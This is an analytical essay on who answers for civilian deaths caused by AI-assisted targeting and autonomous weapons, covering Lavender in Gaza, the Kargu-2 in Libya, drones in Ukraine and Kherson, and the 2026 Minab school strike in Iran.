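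One of +972's sources defended the policy, saying that war leaves no time to investigate every junior militant, so an army has to accept some errors. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and other officers described a wish for revenge, which gives B.'s preference some weight. But people still had to decide how many of the method's errors to tolerate, and they did so in the same weeks, when that wish for revenge could affect their decision too.

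The claim that there was no time for careful review is weaker. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target center around the clock. If each worked eight hours a day, together they could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 names in just over two weeks. Many had other work, including on the buildings that Gospel recommended as targets. Still, it looks as if commanders could have allowed careful review at a slower pace but preferred a faster one, which makes it harder to argue that they took all feasible precautions.

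Lawyers disagree about how much doubt obliges an attacker to treat someone as a civilian, but an army that has measured a 10 percent error rate cannot claim it had no doubt. Andersin argues that if civilian deaths were foreseeable, it was unlawful to keep using a flawed system without safeguards. Convicting a particular general would be harder than showing that the system's use was unlawful, because he could reply that he never meant to kill any civilian and believed each target was probably a militant. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose treating the software as the commander's "digital subordinate" to get around this kind of defence.

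It may also be hard to identify the commander responsible. One officer told +972 that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord," and that nobody senior made such decisions. The Post reports that senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation had come from an algorithm or a human source. A general could honestly say that he did not know how much he was relying on Lavender, but he would then have to explain why he had not asked.

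Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the systems made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. That is plausible, since every strike could have its own target file, score and signature. The same files could also incriminate the people who set the policy, if a court obtained them. A single file would show only an officer accepting someone as a likely militant, but a court that read a thousand together would see when the score threshold was lowered and who ordered it.

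### The World Central Kitchen strike

The IDF has published no inquiry into its use of Lavender. It told the Guardian that it thoroughly investigates "exceptional incidents", but a civilian death within an accepted error rate is not exceptional by the army's own standards. Yossi Sariel, who championed these systems as head of Unit 8200, announced in September 2024 that he would step down, under pressure over the failure to foresee the October 7 attack. Israeli law treats Gaza as enemy territory and bars its residents from claiming compensation in Israeli courts.

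On April 1, 2024, two days before +972's investigation appeared, an Israeli drone attacked three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, and killed seven aid workers: three Britons, an Australian, a Pole, a dual citizen of the United States and Canada, and a Palestinian. The Washington Times (2024) reported Israel's description of the strike as a "tragic mistake" alongside its denial about Lavender. There is no public evidence that AI helped choose the cars.

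An initial IDF inquiry, finished by April 5, found that officers had mistaken the passengers for Hamas gunmen and had seriously violated the army's procedures. The IDF dismissed a major and a reserve colonel and reprimanded three more senior officers, including the general in charge of Southern Command. The Pentagon took far longer to admit its mistake in Kabul and punished no one for it.

Foreign pressure probably explains much of the speed. Six of the dead were citizens of countries friendly to Israel. Palestinian families who had lost more relatives in a single night had no president to intervene for them. On April 4 President Biden told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that American policy on Gaza would depend on what Israel did to protect civilians and aid workers. Within hours Israel agreed to open another crossing for aid.

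But this case was also easier to punish. The charity had cleared its route with the army, so investigators could compare the strike with a written plan and with orders that the officers had broken. An officer who approved a strike on a junior target after 20 seconds, with 15 civilians in the house, may have broken no order. Military discipline punishes breaches of the rules, so it does little to protect civilians when the rules are permissive. Only the people who wrote the rules could answer for those deaths, and the army has not publicly investigated them.

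American pressure may also have affected the targeting. +972's sources said in April 2024 that the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior militants as targets for strikes on homes, partly because of this pressure. They also said that most homes in Gaza had by then been damaged or destroyed and most residents displaced, so the tracking software could find few families at home. It is impossible to tell how much of the change was due to American pressure.

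### The courts in The Hague

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals. On November 21, 2024, its judges issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Netanyahu and his former defense minister, Yoav Gallant, and for the Hamas commander Mohammed Deif, whom Israel said it had already killed. Israel is not a member of the court, which claims jurisdiction because Palestine joined in 2015.

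The case against the two Israelis is mainly about starvation as a method of warfare and the obstruction of aid. The judges also found reason to believe that both men were responsible as civilian superiors for intentional attacks on civilians, but said the prosecution's material supported this for only two incidents. Nothing public indicates that either incident involved Lavender or Gospel, so a trial might end without any judge examining a threshold.

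A trial is also unlikely. In July 2026 Netanyahu flew to Washington through the airspace of several ICC member states, and Justice in Conflict asked in *Obligations, up in the Air?* (2026) whether they were obliged to arrest him. Eichner (2026), in *Netanyahu tells Mamdani to ‘focus on New York’ amid arrest threat*, reports that Netanyahu called the warrant "bogus." His office linked it to allegations of sexual misconduct against Karim Khan, the former prosecutor who had requested it, which Khan has denied. Two years after the judges issued the warrants, Middle East Monitor still called for a trial in *Two years after the ICC warrant, Israel’s road back to international respect* (2026).

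Meanwhile, President Trump authorized sanctions against the court in February 2025, and by the end of that year his administration had imposed them on 11 judges and prosecutors, most of them over the Israeli case. The sanctions freeze any assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the people named. Some member states have begun to leave the court under American pressure, according to another post on Justice in Conflict. This pressure has worked to protect the men who led the war, and it is much stronger than the foreign pressure that earlier got two Israeli officers dismissed within a week.

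The legal proceeding that deals most directly with the software is South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, which rules on disputes between states. The Post reports that South Africa questions in its case whether software made crucial decisions about bombing targets. The court could hold Israel responsible without identifying the officer who set a threshold, but it has not yet ruled on the merits, and it would need records that Israel does not want to release. Legal scholars have assessed the software without those records. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), by Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis which concluded that Lavender violates the law of war.

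### What suppliers cut off

Companies that sell computing power to the Israeli military can also penalize it by withdrawing services, without a court's involvement. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. In August journalists reported that Unit 8200 was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and that officers had used it to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. On September 25, after a new review and months of protest by employees, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

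Microsoft said its reason was mass surveillance of civilians, which its terms of service forbid. It made no finding about any strike and kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The unit had reportedly already moved the archive off Microsoft's servers and planned to transfer it to Amazon.

A supplier can act much faster than a court, but it can withhold only what it supplies. Microsoft, for example, could not switch off Lavender. Unit 8200's leaders had once considered hiring Palantir to analyze their data but decided to build their own software. Zeteo's *Big Tech Is Powering Israel's AI War Machine* describes a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which found that Israel has invested heavily in embedding AI across its forces and set up an AI and autonomy administration in its defense ministry. For such a military, losing a cloud provider is only an expensive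 inconvenience.

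## Weapons that strike without a link to an operator: Libya and Ukraine

By all accounts, a person approved each strike in Gaza, even if the review was brief. Some newer drones can finish an attack after losing contact with the person who launched them. The attacker then has nobody at the scene and nobody controlling the weapon during the last part of its flight, so no one can call off the strike if a school bus drives into view.

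### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known case comes from Libya's civil war. Forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked the capital, Tripoli, in April 2019. Turkey sent drones, air defenses and advisers to help the UN-recognized government, whose troops went on the offensive in March 2020. The UN panel monitoring an arms embargo on Libya wrote in its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) that, during this offensive, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops.

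The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives and explodes. The Panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition," which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

The ICRC reprints the passage as a case study in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Panel's wording does not establish that a machine chose to attack humans, though people often cite the passage as the first such case. The "or" leaves open which weapon hit which convoy, and "programmed to" describes how someone had set up the drones, not what any of them did on a particular day. The passage gives no date or place for a Kargu-2 strike and names no victims. The Panel mentions "significant casualties" in the next paragraph, but that sentence seems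 to be about Haftar's air-defense systems. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also points out that the Panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

The evidence behind the passage is hard to check. A footnote to that part of the report cites confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, think-tank articles, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. STM, the manufacturer, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. A flight log could show whether the drone did so, but none seems to be public, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys most of its records.

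The Panel accused a state of breaking the rules only over the delivery of the Kargu-2. Its list of embargo violations names Turkey as responsible for the transfer to Libya, which was identified on May 27, 2020. The Panel also called the embargo "totally ineffective." There seems to be no public record of anyone being held accountable for what the drones did in Libya.

It isn't clear that they did anything illegal. An army may attack supply convoys and retreating soldiers, but not soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A drone that recognizes trucks and human shapes could easily miss the difference. If a Kargu-2 killed surrendering soldiers in Libya, as Sparrow's imaginary aircraft did, the operator might never have known, because a drone without a data link sends back no pictures.

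### Why jamming moves the guidance on board

In Ukraine both armies have a practical reason to let drones fly the last stretch by themselves. The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches its video and steers it by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and strong enough noise prevents the drone from receiving the pilot's commands.

Jamming a drone's radio link works best just before impact. A radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose the drone is 10 kilometers from its pilot, and its target is a truck carrying a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. When the drone is 1 kilometer from the truck, the jamming it receives is about 100 times as strong as the pilot's signal. At 100 meters, the ratio is 10,000. The drone is also descending, so hills and trees are more likely to block the pilot's signal. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing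 a fiber-optic cable, and others carry software that can guide them without the pilot.

Valle (2026) reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones in Ukraine") that pilots still fly drones by hand, while neural networks recognize objects and steer the last stretch, which is called terminal guidance. In a typical design, the pilot sees a truck and marks it on the screen. The software stores what the marked patch of the image looks like, then searches each new video frame for the closest match and turns the drone to center it in the picture. If the link drops, the software keeps doing this until the drone hits the truck.

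If a program only follows the truck the pilot marked, the pilot has chosen the target, but a program that looks for any truck and attacks the one it finds chooses the target itself. The two can use much of the same software and the same camera. A drone can also switch from the first to the second in flight, if its programmers let it search for a new match after it loses the marked truck. Under the usual definition, it would become an autonomous weapon at that moment, even though it wasn't one at launch.

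### What was in use by late 2026

At least as of Valle's report in June 2026, a person usually picked the target on the front line. The clearest reports of drones that can choose their own targets concern long-range attacks on cities. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2 with autonomously guided drones. Russia began developing the technology in 2023. Its forces now have drones and cruise missiles that can navigate without satellites, and some designs can also find, select and strike a target without an operator.

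UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* shows why autonomy appeals to Russia. Kyiv has two "domes" of jamming that block Shaheds, Russia's main long-range attack drones, when they depend on GPS or radio control. Autonomous Shaheds still get through, according to the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov.

"Autonomous" describes different capabilities here. A drone that recognizes landmarks to reach a power station chosen by a planner is no more independent in its choice of target than an old cruise missile. A drone that reaches Kyiv and then looks for something resembling a power station makes part of that choice itself. Kryzhanivska's account shows that some Russian designs can select targets this way, but not that the drones of December 2 did. The Libyan evidence has the same weakness, because it is much easier to find out what a weapon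 can do than what it did on a given day.

Kryzhanivska writes that Russia has recently sent dozens of jet-powered drones by day, although they are more effective at night, and that analysts suspect it is training and calibrating autonomous systems for later attacks. If the analysts are right, Russia is exposing people in Kyiv to a weapons test. The officers who ordered it could hardly call a bad result unforeseeable, since they would have launched the drones partly to learn how the software behaves.

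Other militaries and manufacturers prefer to keep the decision with a person, or say they do, as STM in effect did in its denial. Valle's article describes full autonomy as perhaps technically possible but hardly desirable militarily, which makes sense if the drone might waste itself on a decoy or attack its own side. These risks are probably a more dependable restraint than a company's promise, because an army that ignored them would suffer the losses itself. But the restraint could weaken as recognition software improves, since armies would then lose fewer drones to decoys, even if the software were no better at recognizing civilians.

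Even a sincere promise to keep a human in charge of the final decision is ambiguous when a weapon uses terminal guidance. Suppose a pilot marks a truck as the target, and the link then fails for ten seconds. Marking the truck was the last human decision, and the software makes every later one, including whether the object ahead is still the same truck.

### Robots in place of soldiers

Drones have also changed who is near the front to see such an attack. Farr (2026) argues in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* that drones have emptied the front line of people. Soldiers scatter and dig in because a drone may attack anything that moves. They then need more batteries, jamming gear and building materials, but a truck bringing these supplies is an easy target. Farr draws on *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026), which examines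 how Ukraine has responded by sending robots.

Ukrainian ground robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026, about 240 a day, and 25,143 in August, about 810 a day. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) gives these figures from Delta, the Ukrainian military's battlefield management system. Andrii Kupriianov, a battalion commander in the Third Army Corps, said that robots handled about 80 percent of the corps's front-line logistics, according to *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (EconoTimes, 2026).

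Few of these machines fight. Farr puts supply and evacuation at roughly 19 of every 20 tasks in the units that use robots most. If the same ratio held everywhere, the August figure would imply about 1,300 missions of other kinds that month. Some attacks are large, though. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault by 28 armed ground vehicles in which no soldier took part, and which Russian drones defeated. Kupriianov also described a bomber drone that carried a ground robot loaded with explosives over the Russian positions and dropped it behind them.

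Russia uses ground robots too. Ukraine says that it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, and that the losses forced Russia to put soldiers and armored vehicles back on supply runs. But Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally since 2022 was only 3,213 as of November 23. The two figures can't be counts of the same thing. One may include damaged robots and the other only destroyed ones.

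A robot that carries batteries or brings back a wounded soldier raises few questions about targeting, and it may save the life of whoever would have made the trip. Like a drone crew, the operator of an armed robot can wait before shooting without risking their own life. But soldiers at the scene can also witness what happens, find wounded civilians, accept a surrender, and report a crime by their own side. After an assault by 28 machines, the attacking army's only account of what happened is what the cameras recorded.

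### A lost link and the wrong vehicle

The following case is invented, but it uses only technology that drones in Ukraine already have. A pilot sees an army truck on a village road 10 kilometers away and marks it as the target when the drone is 300 meters from it. The drone flies at 30 meters a second, so it will hit in ten seconds. The link drops at once. Four seconds later the truck turns behind a barn, and the software loses it. The programmers have programmed the software to look for the closest match, which is a delivery van coming the other way. The drone hits the van and kills a family.

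| | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The truck was military, and the link might fail | Waited until the truck was on an empty stretch of road |
| Commander | Civilians used the road, and links failed often | Forbidden these drones in the village, or required them to abort after losing a target |
| Programmer | The software would look for a substitute, and how often it picked a wrong one in tests | Made it abort by default, and told the army the error rate |
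| State | What its tests showed, if it ran any | Refused to buy or issue the drone with that setting |

The operator did the least wrong but is the easiest to identify, because the recording will carry the operator's name. It will end with an army truck in the center of the picture. An investigator with no other evidence may conclude that the operator aimed poorly, which is the kind of unfair blame Elish describes, or that the strike was correct, since the last image shows a lawful target. Only the wreck of the van would disprove the second conclusion, and it may be behind enemy lines.

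After the link drops, nobody can carry out the Article 57 duty to call off a mistaken attack. Nobody can call off an artillery shell in flight either, but a shell lands near where the gunner aimed. If the truck had driven behind the barn, a shell would probably have hit the road. The drone searched for another target, so the operator would have had to consider every vehicle that might come into its view, not just the people near the truck.

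As with Lavender, the error rate is predictable even though the individual errors are not. Suppose an army makes 1,000 such flights a month. In 500 of them, the link drops after the operator marks a target, and in 50 of those the target leaves the frame. The software then finds the right vehicle again in 30 cases, picks a wrong one in 10, and finds nothing in 10. If the drones were set to abort as soon as they lost the target, the army would avoid the 10 wrong strikes but also lose the 30 correct ones.

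Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on the location. On a road where drones have already driven away everyone except soldiers, nearly all the vehicles struck by mistake will be military too, and a commander could defend the riskier setting. In an inhabited village, most of them may be civilian, and that setting would be reckless. The programmer can't make this judgment without knowing where the army will use the drone, and the operator has only seconds to make it, so the commander should make it, provided the state has told the commander the error rates.

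Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, to which Russia and Ukraine are both parties, also requires governments to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A review would be inadequate if it tested how well the software tracks a truck but not what it does after losing one. If a government skipped that second test, its commanders could truthfully say they did not know how the drone would behave after losing its target, and the people who approved the drone would be at fault.

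A criminal conviction is unlikely because nobody meant to kill the family. A government could still discipline the commander, pay the relatives, and change the setting, but only if it learned that the drone hit a van. It would not learn this if its army counted every lost link after a correct marking as a probable hit. Countries negotiating in Geneva have also considered rules for such weapons.

### What the Commission found in Kherson

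The operators who attacked Kherson, in southern Ukraine, stayed linked to their drones and could see whom they were attacking. Russian troops captured the city early in the 2022 invasion and withdrew across the Dnipro River that November. Since July 2024, their drone units have systematically attacked civilians on the side they left. Locals call the attacks a "human safari," according to Euromaidan Press (2025).

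*They are hunting us*, a May 2025 report by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, describes drone attacks in Kherson city and 16 other localities along more than 100 kilometers of the Dnipro River. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by March 10, 2025. Drones dropped explosives on people who were walking, cycling or waiting for a bus. Sometimes the operators waited to strike a car until it had stopped and its passengers were opening the doors. Drones also hit ambulances, and a woman from the village of Veletenske saw a driver burn to death in one that had come to help her.

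The drones had cameras that let a pilot watch, choose a victim and release the explosive, so these attacks were clearly not machine errors. Most took place in daylight, and the investigators found no soldiers or military equipment at the places and times they examined. They concluded that the attacks were war crimes, and that they also amounted to murder as a crime against humanity because they were widespread and systematic and followed an organized policy.

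The attackers supplied much of the evidence. Russian Telegram channels posted hundreds of videos from the drones, some set to music, with captions threatening anyone who moved in a "red zone." The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine examined more than 300 videos and located where 124 of them were filmed. Its investigators found and interviewed people who appeared in the videos, and collected medical reports and death certificates. They interviewed 91 people in all. One, a 33-year-old man, had hidden under a tree while a drone hovered above him. He jumped aside just before it dropped an explosive, which injured his leg in five places. Pictures of the attack were on Telegram, so the investigators could compare his account with the attacker's recording.

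The channels also helped identify the units. Their posts credited drone teams from the 18th Combined Arms Army and the "Dnepr" Group of Forces, and the Commission confirmed that both operated in the area. The most active channel, which had about 50,000 subscribers, was registered with Russia's communications regulator, so Russian officials presumably know who runs it.

By October, the Commission's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) had found the same pattern along more than 300 kilometers in three regions, where the attacks had killed over 200 civilians and injured 2,000 since July 2024. The Commission now concluded that the attacks were part of a policy to drive people out and amounted to the crime against humanity of forcible transfer. Its investigators had geolocated 247 of more than 500 videos of the crimes covered in the report, which also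 dealt with deportations. They had identified individual drone operators and traced their units' chain of command up to Colonel-General Mikhail Teplinsky, who commands the "Dnepr" group and reports to Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff.

This is far more than outsiders have learned about most of the strikes in Somalia or Gaza, even though the attackers in Kherson were just as absent from the places they hit. A pilot across a river still needs a camera to aim, and its recording can be better evidence than a frightened witness's memory of a gunman. Outsiders rarely get to see such recordings, but they could in Kherson because the Russian units or their supporters published the videos to frighten people.

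Investigators also needed access to the victims. Ukraine cooperated with them, and the survivors lived on its side of the river. The same Commission could not reach a conclusion about Russia's allegation that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians on the other bank. Russia did not let it in or answer its questions, and the former residents it interviewed had not seen such attacks themselves.

The technology from the lost-link scenario could make a case like Kherson harder to prove. Today a pilot who follows an ambulance until it stops has plainly chosen it. If the drone had flown the last stretch without a link, the pilot could say that the software had switched from an army truck to the ambulance, and there might be no footage from after the link was lost to disprove it. Even now the video from a drone that explodes on impact stops just before it hits, though a second drone often films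 the result. A doubtful recording might excuse one pilot but would be a poor excuse for a unit that hit dozens of ambulances, so investigators would have to rely more on patterns across many strikes.

The drone's manufacturer had little influence. Many of the attackers used models from DJI, a Chinese company that sells them for civilian use. DJI said in April 2022 that it had suspended business in Russia and Ukraine, and it forbade its dealers to sell there, but its drones still reached the front. Unlike Microsoft, which could disable a cloud service, DJI no longer controlled its products once they were sold.

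The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine asked Russia to hold the perpetrators to account, especially commanders and others who gave the orders. The Commission can investigate but cannot arrest anyone, and in May 2025 it knew of no steps Russia had taken to stop the attacks. That July, General Teplinsky showed Russia's defense minister a drone control system that let his forces fly to "a unified plan" and track their drone use. If the system stores this data, its records could show which team flew over which street, and perhaps what he knew. By October, Russia had not answered 35 written requests from the Commission.

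## The Minab school strike of February 2026: how it happened

On the morning of February 28, 2026, in the first hour or so of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Unlike the drone pilots in Kherson, who could see whom they were attacking, the Americans who aimed the missiles were apparently relying on a database that listed the school as part of a naval base. US forces were using AI to help choose targets that day. There is wide agreement that the database was wrong, but much less about whether AI contributed to the mistake.

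### A school on a former naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shared a block with naval buildings of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, explains that the school building was once part of the base. Sometime between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians fenced it off, removed watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They also painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the school had had an online presence for years and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

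Albergotti calls the changes in the satellite images "subtle," while Just Security calls them "strong visual markers" of a school. Colored walls are hard to see from directly overhead, but a fence and a sports field are not. An analyst who compared an old image with a new one would probably have noticed them, but one who saw only the new image and already believed the whole block was a base might have assumed the field was for the sailors.

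### The attack

US officials said strikes across Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time. The provincial governor said the school was struck an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). According to Just Security, between 170 and 264 pupils were present.

The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships. Munitions experts matched fragments to a Tomahawk, and the investigative group Bellingcat located a video of one hitting the base next door the same day. No other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

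Accounts differ on the number of missiles. Just Security describes three hits "in rapid succession." After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, reports two missiles. The interval between the first two hits is also uncertain, because if the principal had time to move the children and call their parents, it must have been at least a few minutes.

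In September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States intentionally targeted the school building, as summarized in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026). It rejected the explanation that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident. The mission's finding does not mean that anyone knew there were children inside.

### Counting the dead

Early death tolls were mostly higher than later ones. On March 11, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) put the toll at at least 175, and Just Security gives at least 165. Six UN experts wrote that at least 168 people had died, in a July letter to the US government published by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR, 2026).

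The more detailed counts are lower. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. These figures add up to 155. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The two totals are close, so the true number is probably near them.

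Iran Prism, an anonymous website that accuses Iran of inflating casualty figures, cites a far lower count from the human rights group Hengaw, which had confirmed only 58 victims by name after three weeks. But that count included only the victims Hengaw could identify, and outsiders had little access. In mid-March, Amnesty International (2026) was still calling on Iran to restore internet access and let independent monitors in.

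Iran's own figures contradict the UN experts' statement that almost all the dead were women and girls. The Danish journalist Calvert (2026) reports in *Eksperter er enige* ("Experts agree") that, according to Iran, 73 of the 120 dead pupils were boys. Even if every adult who died was a woman, women and girls would make up only slightly more than half of the prosecutor's total.

### How the wrong entry survived

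The error began at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to American commands and still listed the school building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used this listing to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current images or intelligence.

The DIA's target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that MIDB's automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, a congressional watchdog pointed out long-standing problems with the system. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

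An American analyst noticed the change in Minab and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not connected to the target database, and the note never reached the commanders. At least two intelligence databases reportedly lacked such a connection. The analyst did the job properly, and the officers who later used the target database entry may not have known about the note. Those who left the systems unconnected for years probably bear the most responsibility.

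The Decoder adds that the building was reviewed several times, but nobody updated the database. Several reviews offer much less protection than they seem to if they all rely on the same record. Four reviews that each catch half of all errors would together miss only one error in 16 if the reviewers worked from separate evidence, but they could miss half if the reviewers all trusted the same entry for the same reasons.

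According to Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. Press TV is Iranian state media and has a motive to make the Americans look reckless, though it was relaying an American report. A warning that an entry is old does not show that the building is now a school, but it alerts the commander that someone needs to check the target again.

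The satellite images should have been another chance to catch the error. The New York Times reported that they were seven years old, and Bloomberg later reported that the failure to update them was among the causes. But if that age is right, the images were taken in 2019, at least three years after the fence went up, and should have shown a separate building with its own entrances. Old imagery therefore can't fully explain the mistake. Someone must have looked at the images without recognizing the change, or not looked closely.

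The review procedure may have made the change harder to recognize. According to Albergotti's sources, people review targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare images taken at different times. But in Minab the clearest sign of a problem was the difference between the old and new images, so reviewers needed the comparison to see why they should ask for it.

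American doctrine also has an optional step, target vetting, to check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this step.

### The pace of the first day

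*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, with the help of Maven Smart System, and 13,000 in its first month. The first day's total was more than twice the month's daily average of about 430.

That pace would leave little time to check a missile launcher that had just appeared. But Albergotti's sources say that the base at Minab would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance, and that it probably came from a list the military had compiled over decades. The building had not moved, and the United States helped choose the day the war began, so the military probably had time to check the target beforehand.

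Checking every target would have been manageable. If comparing an old and a new image of a site takes ten minutes, 21 analysts could check 1,000 sites in one eight-hour shift. The ten minutes is a guess, and many targets would need far longer, but even at an hour each, the same analysts could have finished in six working days.

The military may have lacked enough people to check its targets. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for these jobs in 2017. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team to one person by the time the war began. Shanahan still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, and he seems to be right, because a command short of analysts can start with fewer targets.

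### The argument over AI, from March to November

Within days of the strike, people suspected that AI had played a part. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, and its Claude language models were part of Maven Smart System. In March Cooper confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and said that humans always made the final decision on targets, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*.

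On March 18 Albergotti reported the opposite view. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the humans who gather intelligence, study satellite photos and build target lists. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base was fixed and already on file. They also thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since software can search far more images and public records than a team of analysts.

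Crootof wrote on April 23 that bad data was the likely cause and that whether AI was involved was a distraction. The Pentagon had chosen a flawed process for selecting targets and had dismantled much of the program meant to catch such mistakes. On this view, the Pentagon would be to blame even if an investigation found that AI had played a part, because people decided how to use it.

In September, Bloomberg published an investigation citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) summarizes the causes as outdated intelligence, satellite images not updated in time, and excessive trust in AI. Erfan's account of the same investigation also includes staffing cuts.

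AI became more prominent as others retold the story. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, but the article lists AI as one of several causes. Chennamkulath (2026) also puts AI in the headline, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, but identifies the basic problem as a record that had not been updated after the site changed.

By November, former officials were telling O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. They were speaking about the whole war, not Minab in particular.

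### Three different claims about AI

Much of this disagreement arises because the officials were addressing different claims. Those in March were mainly denying that AI misidentified the school. Those in September, as far as the summaries of Bloomberg's report show, were talking about something closer to AI passing on an outdated record, or its speed leaving too little time for checking.

No public evidence supports the claim that AI misidentified the school. The wrong label dates from when the building was part of the base, and the Iranians had separated the two by 2016, a year before Project Maven began. Just Security reports that officials consider it unlikely that an AI system caused the error. The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map.

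The Decoder says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If so, the school could have been among them. But Albergotti describes Claude's job in Maven as scanning and summarizing documents, and says that language models are far from being able to make targeting decisions. The figure is also close to the number of targets the campaign struck that day, so it may mix up targets that Claude proposed with targets that officers handled in Maven. Even if Claude did suggest the school, it most likely did so because the DIA's entry listed it as a military building.

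The second claim is plausible but unproven. Just Security says that if Maven or a similar tool took in the DIA's old codes without a way to verify them, the AI may have "laundered" an error it did not create, giving it a false air of confidence. An officer who sees a neat symbol on a digital map may not think to ask when someone last checked the record behind it. Anyone with access to Maven's logs could probably find out whether the school's entry passed through the system and what the officer saw.

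If CNN's report is accurate, though, it weakens the laundering theory. It suggests that the people in charge could see how old the data was, at least for some targets, and went ahead anyway. That would be a human decision to accept old intelligence, regardless of which system displayed it.

The third claim, that AI's speed led to less checking, has more support because it fits both the number of targets and Bloomberg's account of the inquiry. Erfan says the inquiry found reliance on an AI system for work that used to take human analysts hours. Albergotti's sources said in March that AI had not caused this error, but they also worried about whether reviewers could keep up with the number of targets it was compiling.

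But slow armies also fail to update files, as Belgrade showed, and this entry had been wrong for about ten years. The faster software doesn't explain why nobody corrected it in 2019, though it may explain why a command could plan more than 1,000 strikes for a single day without a matching increase in people checking them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armies use these systems "primarily to maximize operational efficiency," which means generating as many targets as possible.

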